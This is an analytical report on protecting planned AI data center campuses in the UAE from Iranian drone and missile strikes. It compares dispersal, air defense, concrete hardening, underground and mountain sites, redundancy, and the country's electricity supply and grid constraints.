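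Soliman accepts that the strikes were deliberate but argues that they failed. The Gulf still has long-term state money and cheap energy, and it is well placed to serve South Asia and East Africa. Brookfield Asset Management confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

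Those statements come from people with money or national prestige at stake, and Soliman was writing during the ceasefire. He noted that the big American technology companies had mostly stayed silent, that some were waiting, and that much would depend on a lasting agreement between Washington and Tehran. The June deal collapsed within weeks. A company that drops a plan for the Gulf has no reason to announce it, so the war probably put off more investors than public commitments suggest.

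The evidence since then still supports Soliman's view of the UAE itself. Work on the first phase continued, Khazna reported no slowdown in demand, and AWS said it was replacing its damaged Emirati infrastructure. The strikes seem to have affected the design of Gulf data centers more than the decision to build them. Even while arguing in May that Iran had failed, Soliman wanted the Gulf states to choose sites in a way that "avoids concentrating gigawatt-scale capacity in a single target-rich cluster".

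## How dispersal and protection limit damage

Soliman's advice against putting gigawatts of capacity in one cluster was the first of his four requirements for building AI data centers in the Gulf. The others were spare power and cooling, so that a damaged site can keep running; physical and cyber protection included from the design stage; and defense arrangements that give data centers the same priority as energy facilities. He did not specify how many sites a country should have or how large each could safely be. The plan Reuters described would only partly follow his advice, because Stargate UAE would still put a gigawatt in one place.

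### A worked example with 40 drones

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 drones attack the full 5-gigawatt campus and defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. That is Soliman's rate for drones across the region, and the UAE's own may differ. On average, two drones get through. The chance of stopping all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 87 percent.

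The damage depends on how much of the campus stops running after a hit. If the buildings relied on each other so heavily that any hit stopped the whole campus, the expected loss (the average over many such attacks) would be 87 percent of 5 gigawatts, or about 4.4 gigawatts.

Suppose the same capacity were split among ten 500-megawatt sites, with four drones flying at each, and any hit stopped the site it struck but no others. Each site would have about an 18.5 percent chance of being hit at least once. The expected loss across all ten would be about 0.9 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of the expected loss with a single campus.

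Splitting the campus into ten sites does not help defenders stop more drones. Two still get through on average, and the chance of at least one hit is still 87 percent, but each hit now disables 500 megawatts instead of 5,000. Losing all 5,000 megawatts in one attack was the most likely outcome for the single campus. With ten sites, it would happen about once in 20 million attacks, provided that the sites were independent of each other.

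Dispersal does not reduce the damage, however, if a hit stops only the 100-megawatt building it strikes. Two hits then take about 0.2 gigawatts offline, whether the 50 buildings stand on one site or ten.

The example also covers only one attack. If ten such attacks came before any repairs, the expected loss across the ten sites would be 4.4 gigawatts, the same as for the single campus after one attack. Dispersal therefore limits the damage from one attack much better than from a long campaign, unless the owner can make repairs between attacks. AWS's repairs in the Gulf have taken many months.

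### Dispersal pays when it removes shared failures

The difference between 4.4 and 0.2 gigawatts comes entirely from shared failure, the loss of several buildings at once because they depend on the same thing. On a campus, they might share a substation, gas supply, cooling plant, network link or control software.

Without the campus's electrical and cooling plans, an outsider can't tell which of the two extremes is closer to the truth. The AWS outage in March is a reason to doubt the optimistic one, because a fire in one building ended with two zones out of service. But AWS's zones also shared software that an AI campus might not need, so the comparison is only approximate.

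Engineers can remove some shared failures without moving anything. If the Abu Dhabi campus consisted of ten 500-megawatt blocks, each with its own power, cooling and network connections, and the drones were spread evenly among them, the expected loss would again be 0.9 gigawatts. Dividing the site's 26 square kilometers into ten equal plots would put their centers about 1.6 kilometers apart, far enough to keep a fire from spreading between them.

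Placing data centers far apart helps with failures that dividing one campus into separate blocks can't prevent. The blocks would still rely on the same part of the national grid, and one evacuation order could empty every building. They would also depend on the same local air defenses, which might fail or run out of ammunition. A single campus would remain a more attractive target than scattered sites if Iran wants to frighten investors.

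Sites that are far apart can still fail together if they share infrastructure or software. If the ten sites shared substations in pairs, they would behave like five 1-gigawatt sites, and the expected loss in the example would rise from 0.9 to 1.7 gigawatts. If all ten relied on one vulnerable part of the grid, the benefit of dispersal could disappear. A flawed update to a common control system could also stop all ten.

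*Fighting for the Light*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, notes that protecting the main targets in Ukraine's electricity grid became more important as Russian strikes reduced the number of intersections. Each surviving intersection had to carry more of the load. Adding independent sites has the opposite effect, making each one less critical.

### Ten sites need ten defenses

The main objection to dispersal is that a country has limited radars, launchers and trained crews, and spreading them over ten sites may leave each site less protected.

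If the defenders stop 90 percent of the drones at each small site instead of 95 percent, the expected loss rises from 0.9 gigawatts to about 1.7, which is still far below the 4.4 gigawatts for the single campus. The interception rate at the small sites would have to fall to about 60 percent for the two plans to have the same expected loss.

The objection is much more serious if the campus's buildings are already independent. Moving them to ten weaker sites would then make the project less safe, because a fall from 95 to 90 percent would double the expected loss from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.4, with no offsetting benefit.

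The table shows how the expected loss changes with the number of sites if the same 40 drones are divided evenly among them and any hit stops the whole site.

| Number of sites | Capacity of each | Expected loss with 95 percent stopped | Expected loss with 90 percent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 gigawatts | 4.4 gigawatts | 4.9 gigawatts |
| 2 | 2.5 gigawatts | 3.2 gigawatts | 4.4 gigawatts |
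| 5 | 1 gigawatt | 1.7 gigawatts | 2.8 gigawatts |
| 10 | 500 megawatts | 0.9 gigawatts | 1.7 gigawatts |
| 20 | 250 megawatts | 0.5 gigawatts | 1.0 gigawatts |

Most of the benefit of dispersal comes from the first ten sites. Going from one site to ten reduces expected loss by about 3.5 gigawatts, while going from ten to twenty reduces it by only another 0.4 gigawatts and doubles the number of sites to defend. If the extra sites also lowered the interception rate to 90 percent, twenty sites would do no better than ten.

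The plan that Reuters described would probably limit damage slightly less than ten equal sites would. If Stargate UAE stayed as one 1-gigawatt site and the later phases became eight 500-megawatt sites, the expected loss would be about 1.1 gigawatts. This assumes that attackers divide their drones in proportion to capacity and that defenses stop 95 percent of them. Stargate UAE would account for nearly a third of the expected loss, so the case for dedicated defenses would be strongest there.

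An attacker could concentrate its drones on one site instead of dividing them evenly. Kennan Institute researchers found that Russian strikes on Ukraine's power facilities became more concentrated, with more missiles aimed at each facility. Such an attack might well overwhelm the defenses of one small site, but because computing capacity would be dispersed, it could stop no more than 500 megawatts.

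There is some evidence that thinner defenses raised hit rates in this war. *Fences Not F-35s* (Roberts, 2026), an article by a Gulf security specialist at King's College London, reports that after the first weeks Iran launched far fewer weapons, but a larger share of them hit something. Iran may have turned to civilian and industrial sites with weaker defenses. Roberts also considers a deliberate change of tactics and the damage US and Israeli strikes had done to Iran's forces, and does not think anyone can yet separate the three explanations. A fall from 95 to 90 percent at small sites is therefore plausible, but there is no measurement of it from the war.

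### Point defense and area defense

Soliman thinks the Gulf states could protect data center clusters with point defense, area defense or both. Point defense protects one site, so each cluster would have its own layers of missiles, guns and perhaps lasers. Area defense covers a city or a country, so the clusters would rely on the same national system as hospitals, power grids and military bases.

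Soliman asks whether a 50-megawatt facility deserves the same protection as one of 500 megawatts, or as a 5-gigawatt cluster. A cluster of that size starts to look like strategic infrastructure, which a government would probably defend with its best weapons. The case for defending a 500-megawatt site that way is weaker, so if the campus is broken up, each part could lose its claim to dedicated defenses.

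Soliman suspects that area defense could be more expensive, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points, and that it would be risky if the national system let too much through. But the UAE already has a national system and would keep it even if it built no data centers. The fair comparison is between the cost of extending that system to cover the new sites and the cost of giving each site its own defenses.

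Planners could reduce the extra cost by choosing sites near places the country already defends, such as cities and power plants. But some of those places attract attacks themselves, as Al Dhafra Air Base has during the war.

Even a very well-funded area defense has limits. The US Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* concluded that available technology could defeat cruise missiles over the whole contiguous United States, but that an adversary could launch enough to overwhelm the defenses in one location. It also warned that defenders would have very little time to tell a missile from a civilian aircraft. The UAE is about 1 percent of that size, which makes it much easier to defend, but it is much closer to its likely attacker and has busy civilian airports.

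Dispersal and protection can be combined. Long-range interceptors protect an area many kilometers across, so one battery might cover several data centers, each with its own short-range weapons. Ten sites would then need ten sets of short-range defenses but fewer than ten long-range batteries. However, sharing a battery would create a new shared weakness, because every site under it would lose its protection if it ran out of missiles.

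Companies can't protect their data centers from attack by themselves. Emily Harding, in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, points out that technology companies have strong security teams but no air defenses. Harding wants Washington to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. That is meant to deter attacks and would do little for a data center if deterrence failed. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* leaves open whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centers and what the owners would owe in return. The question is simpler for the UAE than for most countries because Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and advises on national security.

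### What jamming and interceptors add

Electronic jamming and interceptors do different jobs, and a site would benefit from having both.

Jamming makes drones miss by disrupting the satellite navigation that many of them use. Its main advantage is that it can be kept up for a long time, because the equipment, once in place, uses no ammunition and costs almost nothing to run. Roberts reports that jamming has diverted a large minority of the drones in big attacks on Ukraine, but he expects it to become less useful as drone makers add other ways to navigate. Diverted drones still come down somewhere, which is less of a concern in the desert than in a city.

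Interceptors destroy the weapons that jamming doesn't divert. Cheaper kinds, such as guns and small interceptor drones, work against slow attack drones, and the UAE has also used helicopters against them. Ballistic missiles are much faster, and stopping them takes guided missiles, which are expensive and scarce. In the first ten days of the war, defenders fired more Patriot interceptors than the factories produce in a year, according to Roberts.

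That shortage is the best argument for using several layers. Suppose jamming diverts half of the drones and interceptors stop 90 percent of the rest. Only 5 percent get through, so a modest layer and a good one together reach the 95 percent in the worked example. The interceptors also have half as many targets, so their ammunition lasts twice as long. The 5 percent figure holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the same drones tended to get past both, more would get through.

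Roberts argues that the Gulf states have spent too much on the scarcest layer of defense and too little on the cheap ones. He would start with nets and cables over the most important equipment. These can make a drone crash or explode before it reaches its target, and an American military task force recommended them for critical infrastructure in January 2026. They can't cover a whole industrial complex, and an explosion above the equipment still scatters fragments. But a data center owner can install them without waiting for the government to buy weapons, and every new site could have them from the day it opens. Guns are a better defense for the most valuable places, but Roberts doubts manufacturers can currently make enough for all the Gulf's critical infrastructure. A shortage would favor fewer and larger sites, or at least a clear ranking of which sites get guns first.

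### Blast-resistant concrete

Concrete and other passive defenses work even when air defenses fail. Walton and Shugart's *Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute study of American air bases in the western Pacific, groups hardening with dispersal, spare capacity, concealment and quick repair. It cites RAND Corporation analysts who found such measures the most cost-effective way to make air bases more resilient. Hardening makes an attack several times more expensive, as Walton explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's 'Aircraft Shelter Gap' with China Creates a Flaw in Deterrence*, but it doesn't make a base invulnerable.

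An air base is an imperfect model for a data center, which can't move and needs constant power and cooling to be useful. An aircraft parked in a shelter needs almost nothing, and its pilot can fly it to another base.

Ukraine's power grid is a better comparison, because a substation also has to keep working under attack. *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes three levels of protection. The first uses sandbags and wire cages full of rocks to stop debris at 90 facilities. The second surrounds important equipment at the main substations with concrete structures. The third uses much heavier structures that can withstand a direct missile strike.

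The second level seems to work well against drones. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research center, reported that of 74 facilities with such concrete, only one had lost an autotransformer (a large transformer that connects high-voltage lines) by mid-October 2025. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025) presents this as a 98 percent success rate against direct attacks, but the figure is the share of facilities that survived, and Russia may never have attacked some of them.

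Reports of individual attacks are more convincing. Kharchenko says one facility kept working after 13 hits in a single attack. Denys Shmyhal, Ukraine's energy minister, told parliament that some of the concrete structures had withstood up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Shmyhal was defending his government's spending, but the two accounts agree. The one transformer that Kharchenko counted as lost took a direct hit from a heavy missile, which suggests that this kind of concrete can't withstand such a hit.

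Shmyhal argues that concrete and burial are a better use of money than interceptors, which always let some weapons through, while RUSI puts air defense first for Ukraine. They probably disagree because they have different weapons in mind. Concrete protects well against drones, but ballistic missiles, RUSI's main concern, can break through it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) recommends combining physical protection with air defense, and the UAE would need both because it faces drones and ballistic missiles.

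A data center is much larger than a transformer. The average one covers about a Manhattan city block, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. Enclosing one in thick walls and a reinforced roof is possible but would be a far bigger job than building a concrete box around a transformer. Philip Wray, an insurance executive in CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes data centers as essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and doubts that owners can do much to harden them against bombs and drones.

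Wray is probably right about existing server halls but too pessimistic about the rest. Transformers, switching equipment and pumps are small enough to shield with the kind of concrete that has worked in Ukraine. Because many buildings share this equipment, protecting it would also help more than its size suggests. In the worked example, it would move the campus from the case where any hit stops everything toward the case where a hit stops one building.

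Builders can't enclose every part of a data center. Outdoor cooling equipment needs free airflow, so they can shield it with walls and nets but can't seal it in concrete. Power lines have to come in from outside, though crews can usually repair a line faster than they can replace a large transformer, which takes months.

Engineers can design the later phases around these structures, but at Stargate UAE they would have to add protection to existing buildings, whose roofs can carry only limited extra weight. The "modifications" that Reuters's sources expected there are therefore more likely to involve outer walls, nets and separate equipment shelters than new roofs over the server halls.

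### Underground halls

Earth absorbs blast and fragments, so an underground hall can protect chips from drones and from many missiles, depending on its depth. In flat desert, the simplest method is to dig a pit, build the hall in it and cover the roof with earth. Soliman's suggestions include banking earth against the walls of an ordinary building, which gives some of the same protection with less digging.

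Heat is the main difficulty in putting a data center underground. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a 500-megawatt hall has to get rid of about 500 megawatts of heat continuously. Soil and rock conduct heat far too slowly to absorb that much, so pumps have to carry it to the surface, where coolers release it into the air or water.

The Gulf's climate makes those surface coolers larger. Summer air there can reach 50°C, as Soliman noted in The National's *Experts say Middle East tech boom poses challenges for energy and water*. A simple air cooler removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between its liquid and the air. If the liquid is at 60°C, that difference is 40 degrees on a 20°C day but 10 degrees on a 50°C day, so removing the same heat takes about four times as much cooling surface. Refrigeration or evaporating water can reduce that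 area but uses more electricity or water.

An underground data center would therefore still have a large, visible part above ground, including its coolers and power connections. If an attack damaged that part, the computers would have to shut down. But the computers, which are the most expensive equipment, would survive, and the owner could restart them after repairs.

The owner of the chips, probably G42, would get most of the benefit. Tenants such as OpenAI would gain relatively more from spare cooling and independent power, which keep the computers running.

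Burying a large data center also only partly hides it, because a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines and coolers to match. Epoch AI has followed the construction of Stargate UAE in commercial satellite images, so secrecy is unlikely to protect a project of that size for long. Secrecy may help a company with a small site in an ordinary-looking building. *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Oracle is wary of publishing the locations of its new Gulf data centers.

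Ukraine has started moving parts of its grid underground, and its experience suggests that such work will be slow even at a small scale. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, finished its first underground substation earlier in 2026 and is working on a second, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). Its chief executive expects a wider program to take years. The UAE could probably build faster, since Ukraine is under attack and short of money, but a 500-megawatt data center is far larger than a substation. Building "some" facilities underground, as Reuters's sources described, is more realistic than burying all 4 gigawatts of the later phases.

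### Mountain sites in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah

Tens of meters of rock can protect a data hall from weapons that would break through concrete, which makes mountain sites attractive for the military's data. Officials are reportedly considering such sites, and Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah are the obvious candidates.

Companies elsewhere already run data centers inside mountains. Reuters mentions examples in the United States, China and Europe, most of which reuse old mines, caves or Cold War bunkers. Lefdal, in a former mine on Norway's west coast, is one of the larger ones and shows roughly how big such a site can be.

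The Lefdal mine already had about 120,000 square meters of usable floor before it housed computers, according to Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*. Its 75 halls could hold 200 megawatts of computers, but only 10 megawatts were running when Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund* appeared. The operator later raised the power supply from 20 megawatts to 80, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports plans for another 80 megawatts within two to three years.

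At its full 200 megawatts, Lefdal would match the capacity of the first block of Stargate UAE. The later phases would need twenty mines of that capacity, or fifty at Lefdal's current 80 megawatts. The UAE would probably have to dig most of its halls from solid rock, whereas Lefdal uses an existing mine. Floor space is a smaller obstacle, because modern AI racks use far more power per square meter than the older equipment on which the 200-megawatt figure is based.

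Lefdal also has an unusually good way to get rid of heat. It draws cold water from the neighboring fjord and passes it through 7.5-megawatt heat exchangers. Twelve of them, totaling 90 megawatts, serve one level of the mine, according to the financial news site BeBeez. With units of the same size, a 50-megawatt facility would need seven, and the 4 gigawatts of the later phases would need more than 530.

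Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah both have coasts, so seawater cooling is possible there in principle. But the water is much warmer than in a Norwegian fjord, so operators would have to pump more of it or add refrigeration, and the intakes and pumps would stay outside the mountain. More of the power equipment than the cooling equipment can go underground. Lefdal put its new transformers in separate halls deep inside the rock, partly to protect them from drones, but the lines that feed them still have to reach the mountain from outside.

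A small military facility fits these limits much better than gigawatts of AI chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts would run about 25,000 chips, which is a lot of computing for one country's armed forces. A facility that size produces a manageable amount of heat, so the builder could afford several cooling systems in different places and enough fuel to run for a long time without the grid. A military that loses its computers in wartime may also lose its ability to fight, which can justify a very high price per megawatt. A commercial tenant would more likely rent cheaper capacity elsewhere.

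Putting gigawatts of computing inside a mountain would also recreate the problem that dispersal is meant to solve, because all the halls would depend on the same few connections to the surface. The rock would protect the computers, but one failure could still stop them all. Every few years, the owner would have to bring huge numbers of replacement chips in through the same tunnels.

Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah are closer to Iran than the city of Abu Dhabi is, so air defenses there would have less warning. That matters little to a deep military hall that can survive a hit, but it would matter more to the surface equipment of a large commercial hall.

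### Spare power and cooling

Of the measures under consideration, spare equipment may help customers the most, because it keeps the computers running after damage elsewhere on the site. It also helps with ordinary breakdowns, so the owner benefits even if there is never an attack.

Redundancy works only if the spare doesn't fail together with the original. Suppose a site has two cooling plants, either of which can serve the whole site, and an attack has a 10 percent chance of disabling each. The chance of losing both is 1 percent if they are far enough apart to fail independently, but 10 percent if they are so close that anything that disables one also disables the other.

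Burying a data center protects its chips, but most of its power and cooling equipment has to stay at or near the surface because generators need air and coolers have to release heat. Duplicate generators and coolers make it less likely that one hit will stop the chips. Backup generators for an entire 1-gigawatt site would amount to a large power station, so an owner may choose to back up only the most urgent work and let the rest stop.

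CNN explains that when one data center fails, customers can usually turn to the data and computing power of another. This works only if the other has spare capacity. If ten 500-megawatt sites all run at full capacity, losing one removes a tenth of the computing, and the others cannot take over any of its work. For them to take over all of it, the network would have to leave 10 percent of its capacity, or 500 megawatts, unused in normal times, which is about 250,000 expensive chips. Owners would probably make room for urgent services by interrupting less urgent ones instead, which is cheaper but means that some customers lose their computing when a site fails.

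All of this spare capacity would still be inside the UAE and within Iran's reach. In July, Soliman (2026) urged the Gulf states to follow Kyiv's response to Russian threats against its digital infrastructure in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*. Kyiv responded in part by moving data to clouds both inside and outside Ukraine. RUSI draws a similar lesson from AWS's advice that its Gulf customers move their work abroad, and doubts that data centers within one country can provide the same resilience.

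That argument is strong for data. A copy in Europe would survive any attack on the Gulf, and Oracle is already offering Gulf customers "digital embassies", according to Nagraj. These are usually data centers abroad where the law of the customer's home country applies, which could avoid some of the rules against moving data out of the country. But a copy of the data doesn't replace the chips. If an attack shut down a gigawatt of computing capacity in the UAE, customers would need the same amount of free capacity elsewhere, and that much is rarely available.

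## Supplying electricity to many sites

Spreading the campus over several sites would not reduce the electricity it needs, and 5 gigawatts is a very large load for the UAE. The country used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate that Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) cite in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a guide for energy lawyers. That is an average of almost 20 gigawatts.

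### How much the campus would use

If "5 gigawatts" is all the power the campus would draw, running constantly would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year (5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours), about 25 percent of the national total. If the figure covers only the computers, a PUE of 1.18 would raise the draw to 5.9 gigawatts and the yearly use to 51.7 terawatt-hours, about 30 percent.

| Part of the project | Yearly use if capacity means total draw | Yearly use if capacity means computers alone |
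|---|---|---|
| First block (200 megawatts) | 1.8 terawatt-hours | 2.1 terawatt-hours |
| Stargate UAE (1 gigawatt) | 8.8 terawatt-hours | 10.3 terawatt-hours |
| Later phases (4 gigawatts) | 35.0 terawatt-hours | 41.3 terawatt-hours |
| Whole campus (5 gigawatts) | 43.8 terawatt-hours | 51.7 terawatt-hours |

The PUE of 1.18 is an estimate, since neither G42 nor Khazna appears to have published one for the campus. It comes from IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release that gives 1.18 as the design value for modern desert data centers in the UAE.

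Zanon's figure of a quarter of current demand fits the reading that the stated capacity is total power draw, but the chip count suggests that it covers only the computers. The same release counts roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in the first block, in systems of 72 that draw about 140 kilowatts each. These roughly 1,400 systems would draw about 196 megawatts before cooling, nearly all of the block's 200 megawatts. Epoch AI also counts the first gigawatt as computers alone.

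So for Stargate UAE, the reading that the power figure covers only the computers is better supported, though the chip count is weaker evidence than it looks because someone may have calculated it from the 200 megawatts. The full 5 gigawatts is a round number from a political announcement and could be read either way. The two readings differ by 0.9 gigawatts, almost the output of a large power station.

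All these figures assume that every chip runs at full capacity all year. At 70 percent of capacity, the larger total falls from 51.7 terawatt-hours to about 36. But the grid must still be able to deliver the full load whenever the computers draw it.

Wood Mackenzie's March 2026 forecast for data centers is far smaller, at just over 6 terawatt-hours for the whole UAE in 2030, up from about 3 in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use more than that at full capacity. The forecast growth equals a constant draw of only about 350 megawatts, enough for the first block and not much more.

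IT Business Net says the forecast covers the ordinary business of renting space to banks, telecom companies and cloud providers. That may explain the figure of 6 terawatt-hours, but a forecaster could also reach it by doubting that the campus will fill up by 2030. Hundt and colleagues add that data centers could take a much larger share of demand if the more optimistic scenarios come true. According to the release, Abu Dhabi's power buyer has used a similar figure in its planning. That is hard to reconcile with the contracts it has signed, which provide at least 1 gigawatt for data centers, or nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year.

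### The supply arranged for Abu Dhabi

The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), which buys all the electricity for the emirate of Abu Dhabi, has a 24-year contract for the output of a 1-gigawatt gas plant in the Al Dhafra region. The Abu Dhabi utility group TAQA owns the plant, has started building it, and says the plant will power data centers. TAQA's transmission company is also due to build grid infrastructure linking the added generation to new sources of demand.

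The second project is a solar farm with batteries by Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-backed renewable energy company. It combines 5.2 gigawatts of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of storage to deliver up to 1 gigawatt day and night, according to Yap in *Building Adaptable Energy Systems in an Age of Rising Demand*. It should start operating in 2027, according to Rahman in *UAE’s clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*.

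The panels' capacity has to be much larger than the load because the sun is down for about half the day. Delivering 1 gigawatt for 24 hours takes 24 gigawatt-hours, which 5.2 gigawatts of panels produce in the equivalent of about 4.6 hours of full sun. The batteries store the surplus and could supply 1 gigawatt for 19 hours, enough for a long night with some left over for losses and a morning of weak sun.

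The two projects may not add up to 2 gigawatts of dependable power. An industry source in MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) described the gas plant as backup for the solar farm, which at the time was designed to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock only from April to October. In a later statement, TAQA promised "flexible baseload power" from the gas plant and did not call it a backup. The gas plant could serve other customers on most days, but it would have to replace the solar farm's output after several days of dust or cloud, so a cautious planner would count the two projects together as 1 gigawatt.

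That is about enough for Stargate UAE, with nothing left for the later phases. But MEED's source called these projects the first phase of power for Abu Dhabi's AI strategy, with more to follow.

Supplying all 5 gigawatts the way Masdar plans to supply the first gigawatt would take 26 gigawatts of solar panels and 95 gigawatt-hours of batteries. If the 5 gigawatts covers only the computers, the totals rise to about 31 gigawatts and 112 gigawatt-hours. Rahman reports that the UAE had only 6.8 gigawatts of renewable capacity at the end of 2024 and was aiming for 19.8 gigawatts by 2030, so this one customer would need more solar capacity than the country's target for all renewables.

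The governments named nuclear power as well as solar as a source of electricity for the campus. The UAE's nuclear power comes from the Barakah plant, whose four reactors total 5.6 gigawatts and can produce around 40 terawatt-hours a year, according to Hundt and colleagues. That is less than the whole campus would use on either reading, and homes and businesses already depend on it. If the campus took Barakah's output, gas plants would have to supply those homes and businesses instead.

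New gas plants are therefore the most likely source for much of the rest. EWEC is planning one of up to 3.3 gigawatts, called Al Nouf, and may build another, Taweelah C. If data centers got all of Al Nouf's output, they would have 4.3 gigawatts, or 5.3 if the Al Dhafra plant counts separately from the solar farm. But other customers will want some of it, since Abu Dhabi's power demand is set to double by 2050 (Rahman, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*).

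The supply already arranged falls 3 to 4.9 gigawatts short, depending on how one counts the gas plant and what "5 gigawatts" means. This shortfall would exist whether the data centers were on one campus or spread across the country. The energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, was worried about demand from data centers less than two weeks after the campus was unveiled. "It's overwhelming," he said, "even for a country like us" (Argus, *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars*, 2025).

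### Lines and substations at every site

A large data center takes power from high-voltage lines through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Engineers normally build in enough spare equipment for the site to keep running when any one line or transformer fails, a rule they call N-1. Large sites need proportionally less spare equipment because many lines can share one spare.

Splitting a 5-gigawatt campus into ten 500-megawatt sites requires more power lines because each site needs its own spare. If each line can carry 500 megawatts, the campus needs 11 lines, including one spare, while the ten sites need two each, or 20 in total. With 250-megawatt lines, the campus needs 21 and the ten sites need 30. The lines to each site should also take different routes, since one fallen tower or explosion could otherwise cut them all.

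The length of the lines matters as much as their number. A site next to a power station or a strong existing substation might need only a short connection, while a remote one could need a new corridor across the desert. Public figures do not show how much spare capacity the national grid has, or where, so nobody outside the utilities can tell whether a given emirate could take another 500 megawatts without major new lines.

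One benefit of dispersal is that a local fault would disconnect less demand from the grid. Data centers protect their computers by switching to batteries and backup generators when the voltage dips, and a fault near a large campus could make all its buildings switch at once. The grid would suddenly lose 5 gigawatts of demand, a quarter of the national average, and power plants would have to cut their output within seconds. Losing a 500-megawatt site would remove only about 2.5 percent of average national demand.

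### Other emirates, other utilities

The UAE sets energy policy nationally, but each emirate carries it out in its own way. EWEC buys power for Abu Dhabi, and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) buys it for Dubai, both largely from privately financed plants. Sharjah and the northern emirates rely more on utilities that run the whole system themselves. With data centers across the country, G42 might have to negotiate with several utilities, each with its own planning process.

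G42 also can't contract with a power station to supply its data centers wherever it builds them. Abu Dhabi lets companies buy certificates showing that they use clean power, but Hundt and colleagues point out that these give no right to buy electricity directly from a generator. A data center in Fujairah would have to buy from the local utility, which would need enough supply of its own or have to buy in bulk from elsewhere. EWEC already balances supply and demand for other emirates as well as Abu Dhabi, so a way to make such bulk purchases already exists.

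Keeping most of the new sites inside the emirate of Abu Dhabi would be simpler. The emirate has most of the country's land, so the sites could be far apart and still deal with one buyer.

The power plants under contract could physically supply distant sites, because a grid pools the output of all its plants. Power from Al Dhafra, Masdar's solar farm or Barakah can support a data center in another emirate if the lines in between can carry it. Barakah is in the far west and Fujairah is on the east coast, so a large new load in Fujairah would use much of the network's length unless nearby power plants supplied it.

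The substations, last stretch of line and any backup generators built for the original campus are much harder to redirect, because they are useful only on or near that site. If TAQA sized the new connection for 5 gigawatts and only 1 gigawatt stays, much of that capacity would go unused. But Reuters's sources did not rule out more capacity at the present site, and neighbors such as factories or solar farms could also use the spare capacity.

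Since Stargate UAE would probably absorb the supply already contracted, EWEC and the other utilities have to find new generating capacity for the later phases anyway. They could put some of it close to the new sites. However, gas plants need pipelines, and solar farms need flat land, which is plentiful in the desert but scarce in the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

### Summer peaks and backup power

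Air conditioning makes summer the hardest season for the UAE's grid. Many of the gas plants that power cooling in August are little used in winter, so they could supply data centers for much of the year. But a data center uses about the same amount of power every month, so in August it adds to a peak that already requires most of the available plants. The difficult hours come after sunset, when the air is still hot and solar panels no longer generate power.

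Data centers make this slightly worse because they need more cooling on hot days. Data centers with 5 gigawatts of computers would draw 6.5 gigawatts instead of 5.9 if a heat wave raised their PUE from 1.18 to 1.3 (an illustrative value). Moving sites to another emirate would not help much, because the whole country is hot at the same time. Al Mazrouei wants more batteries to smooth demand between hours and between seasons. Batteries like Masdar's can power a site overnight, but storing winter power for summer would take hundreds of times as many.

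Each site also needs its own backup power. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, so running a 500-megawatt site for a day would take about 3 million liters, or 100 large road tankers. If every megawatt has a backup, ten sites need the same total backup capacity as one campus, but each needs its own spare generators and fuel store, and fuel deliveries have to reach ten places in an emergency.

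### What Iran hit

Energy facilities have been among Iran's main targets. A Reuters investigation, carried by MarineLink as *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026), found that Iran and its allies had targeted at least 84 Gulf infrastructure sites in at least 135 attacks between February and October. The attacks were often precise and hit vital equipment. Fujairah's port was one of the most frequent targets, with at least 19 strikes, which is a reason for caution about putting data centers in that emirate.

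| Date in 2026 | Facility in the UAE | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Shah gas field | Operations stopped after a drone started a fire |
| Mid-March | Habshan gas complex | Output stopped; supply resumed by 24 March |
| 28 March | Al Taweelah aluminum smelter and its power plant | Power loss and emergency shutdown; repairs of up to a year |
| 3 and 8 April | Habshan gas complex | Operations stopped; full capacity not expected until 2027 |
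| 17 May | Barakah nuclear plant | One reactor relied on emergency diesel generators for about a day |

The Habshan gas complex matters most to data centers. Oman Observer's *UAE's main gas complex to resume full capacity next year after attacks* (2026) reports that it supplies gas across the UAE, and the energy newsletter MEES puts its processing capacity at 6.1 billion cubic feet a day. Its March outage seems to have come in the same week as the outage at Shah reported in Energy Connects' *UAE Gas Field Set Ablaze as Iran Strikes Hit Energy Supplies*. Habshan had restarted by 24 March, according to bne IntelliNews' *ADNOC restarts Habshan gas plant while LNG export disruptions continue* (2026).

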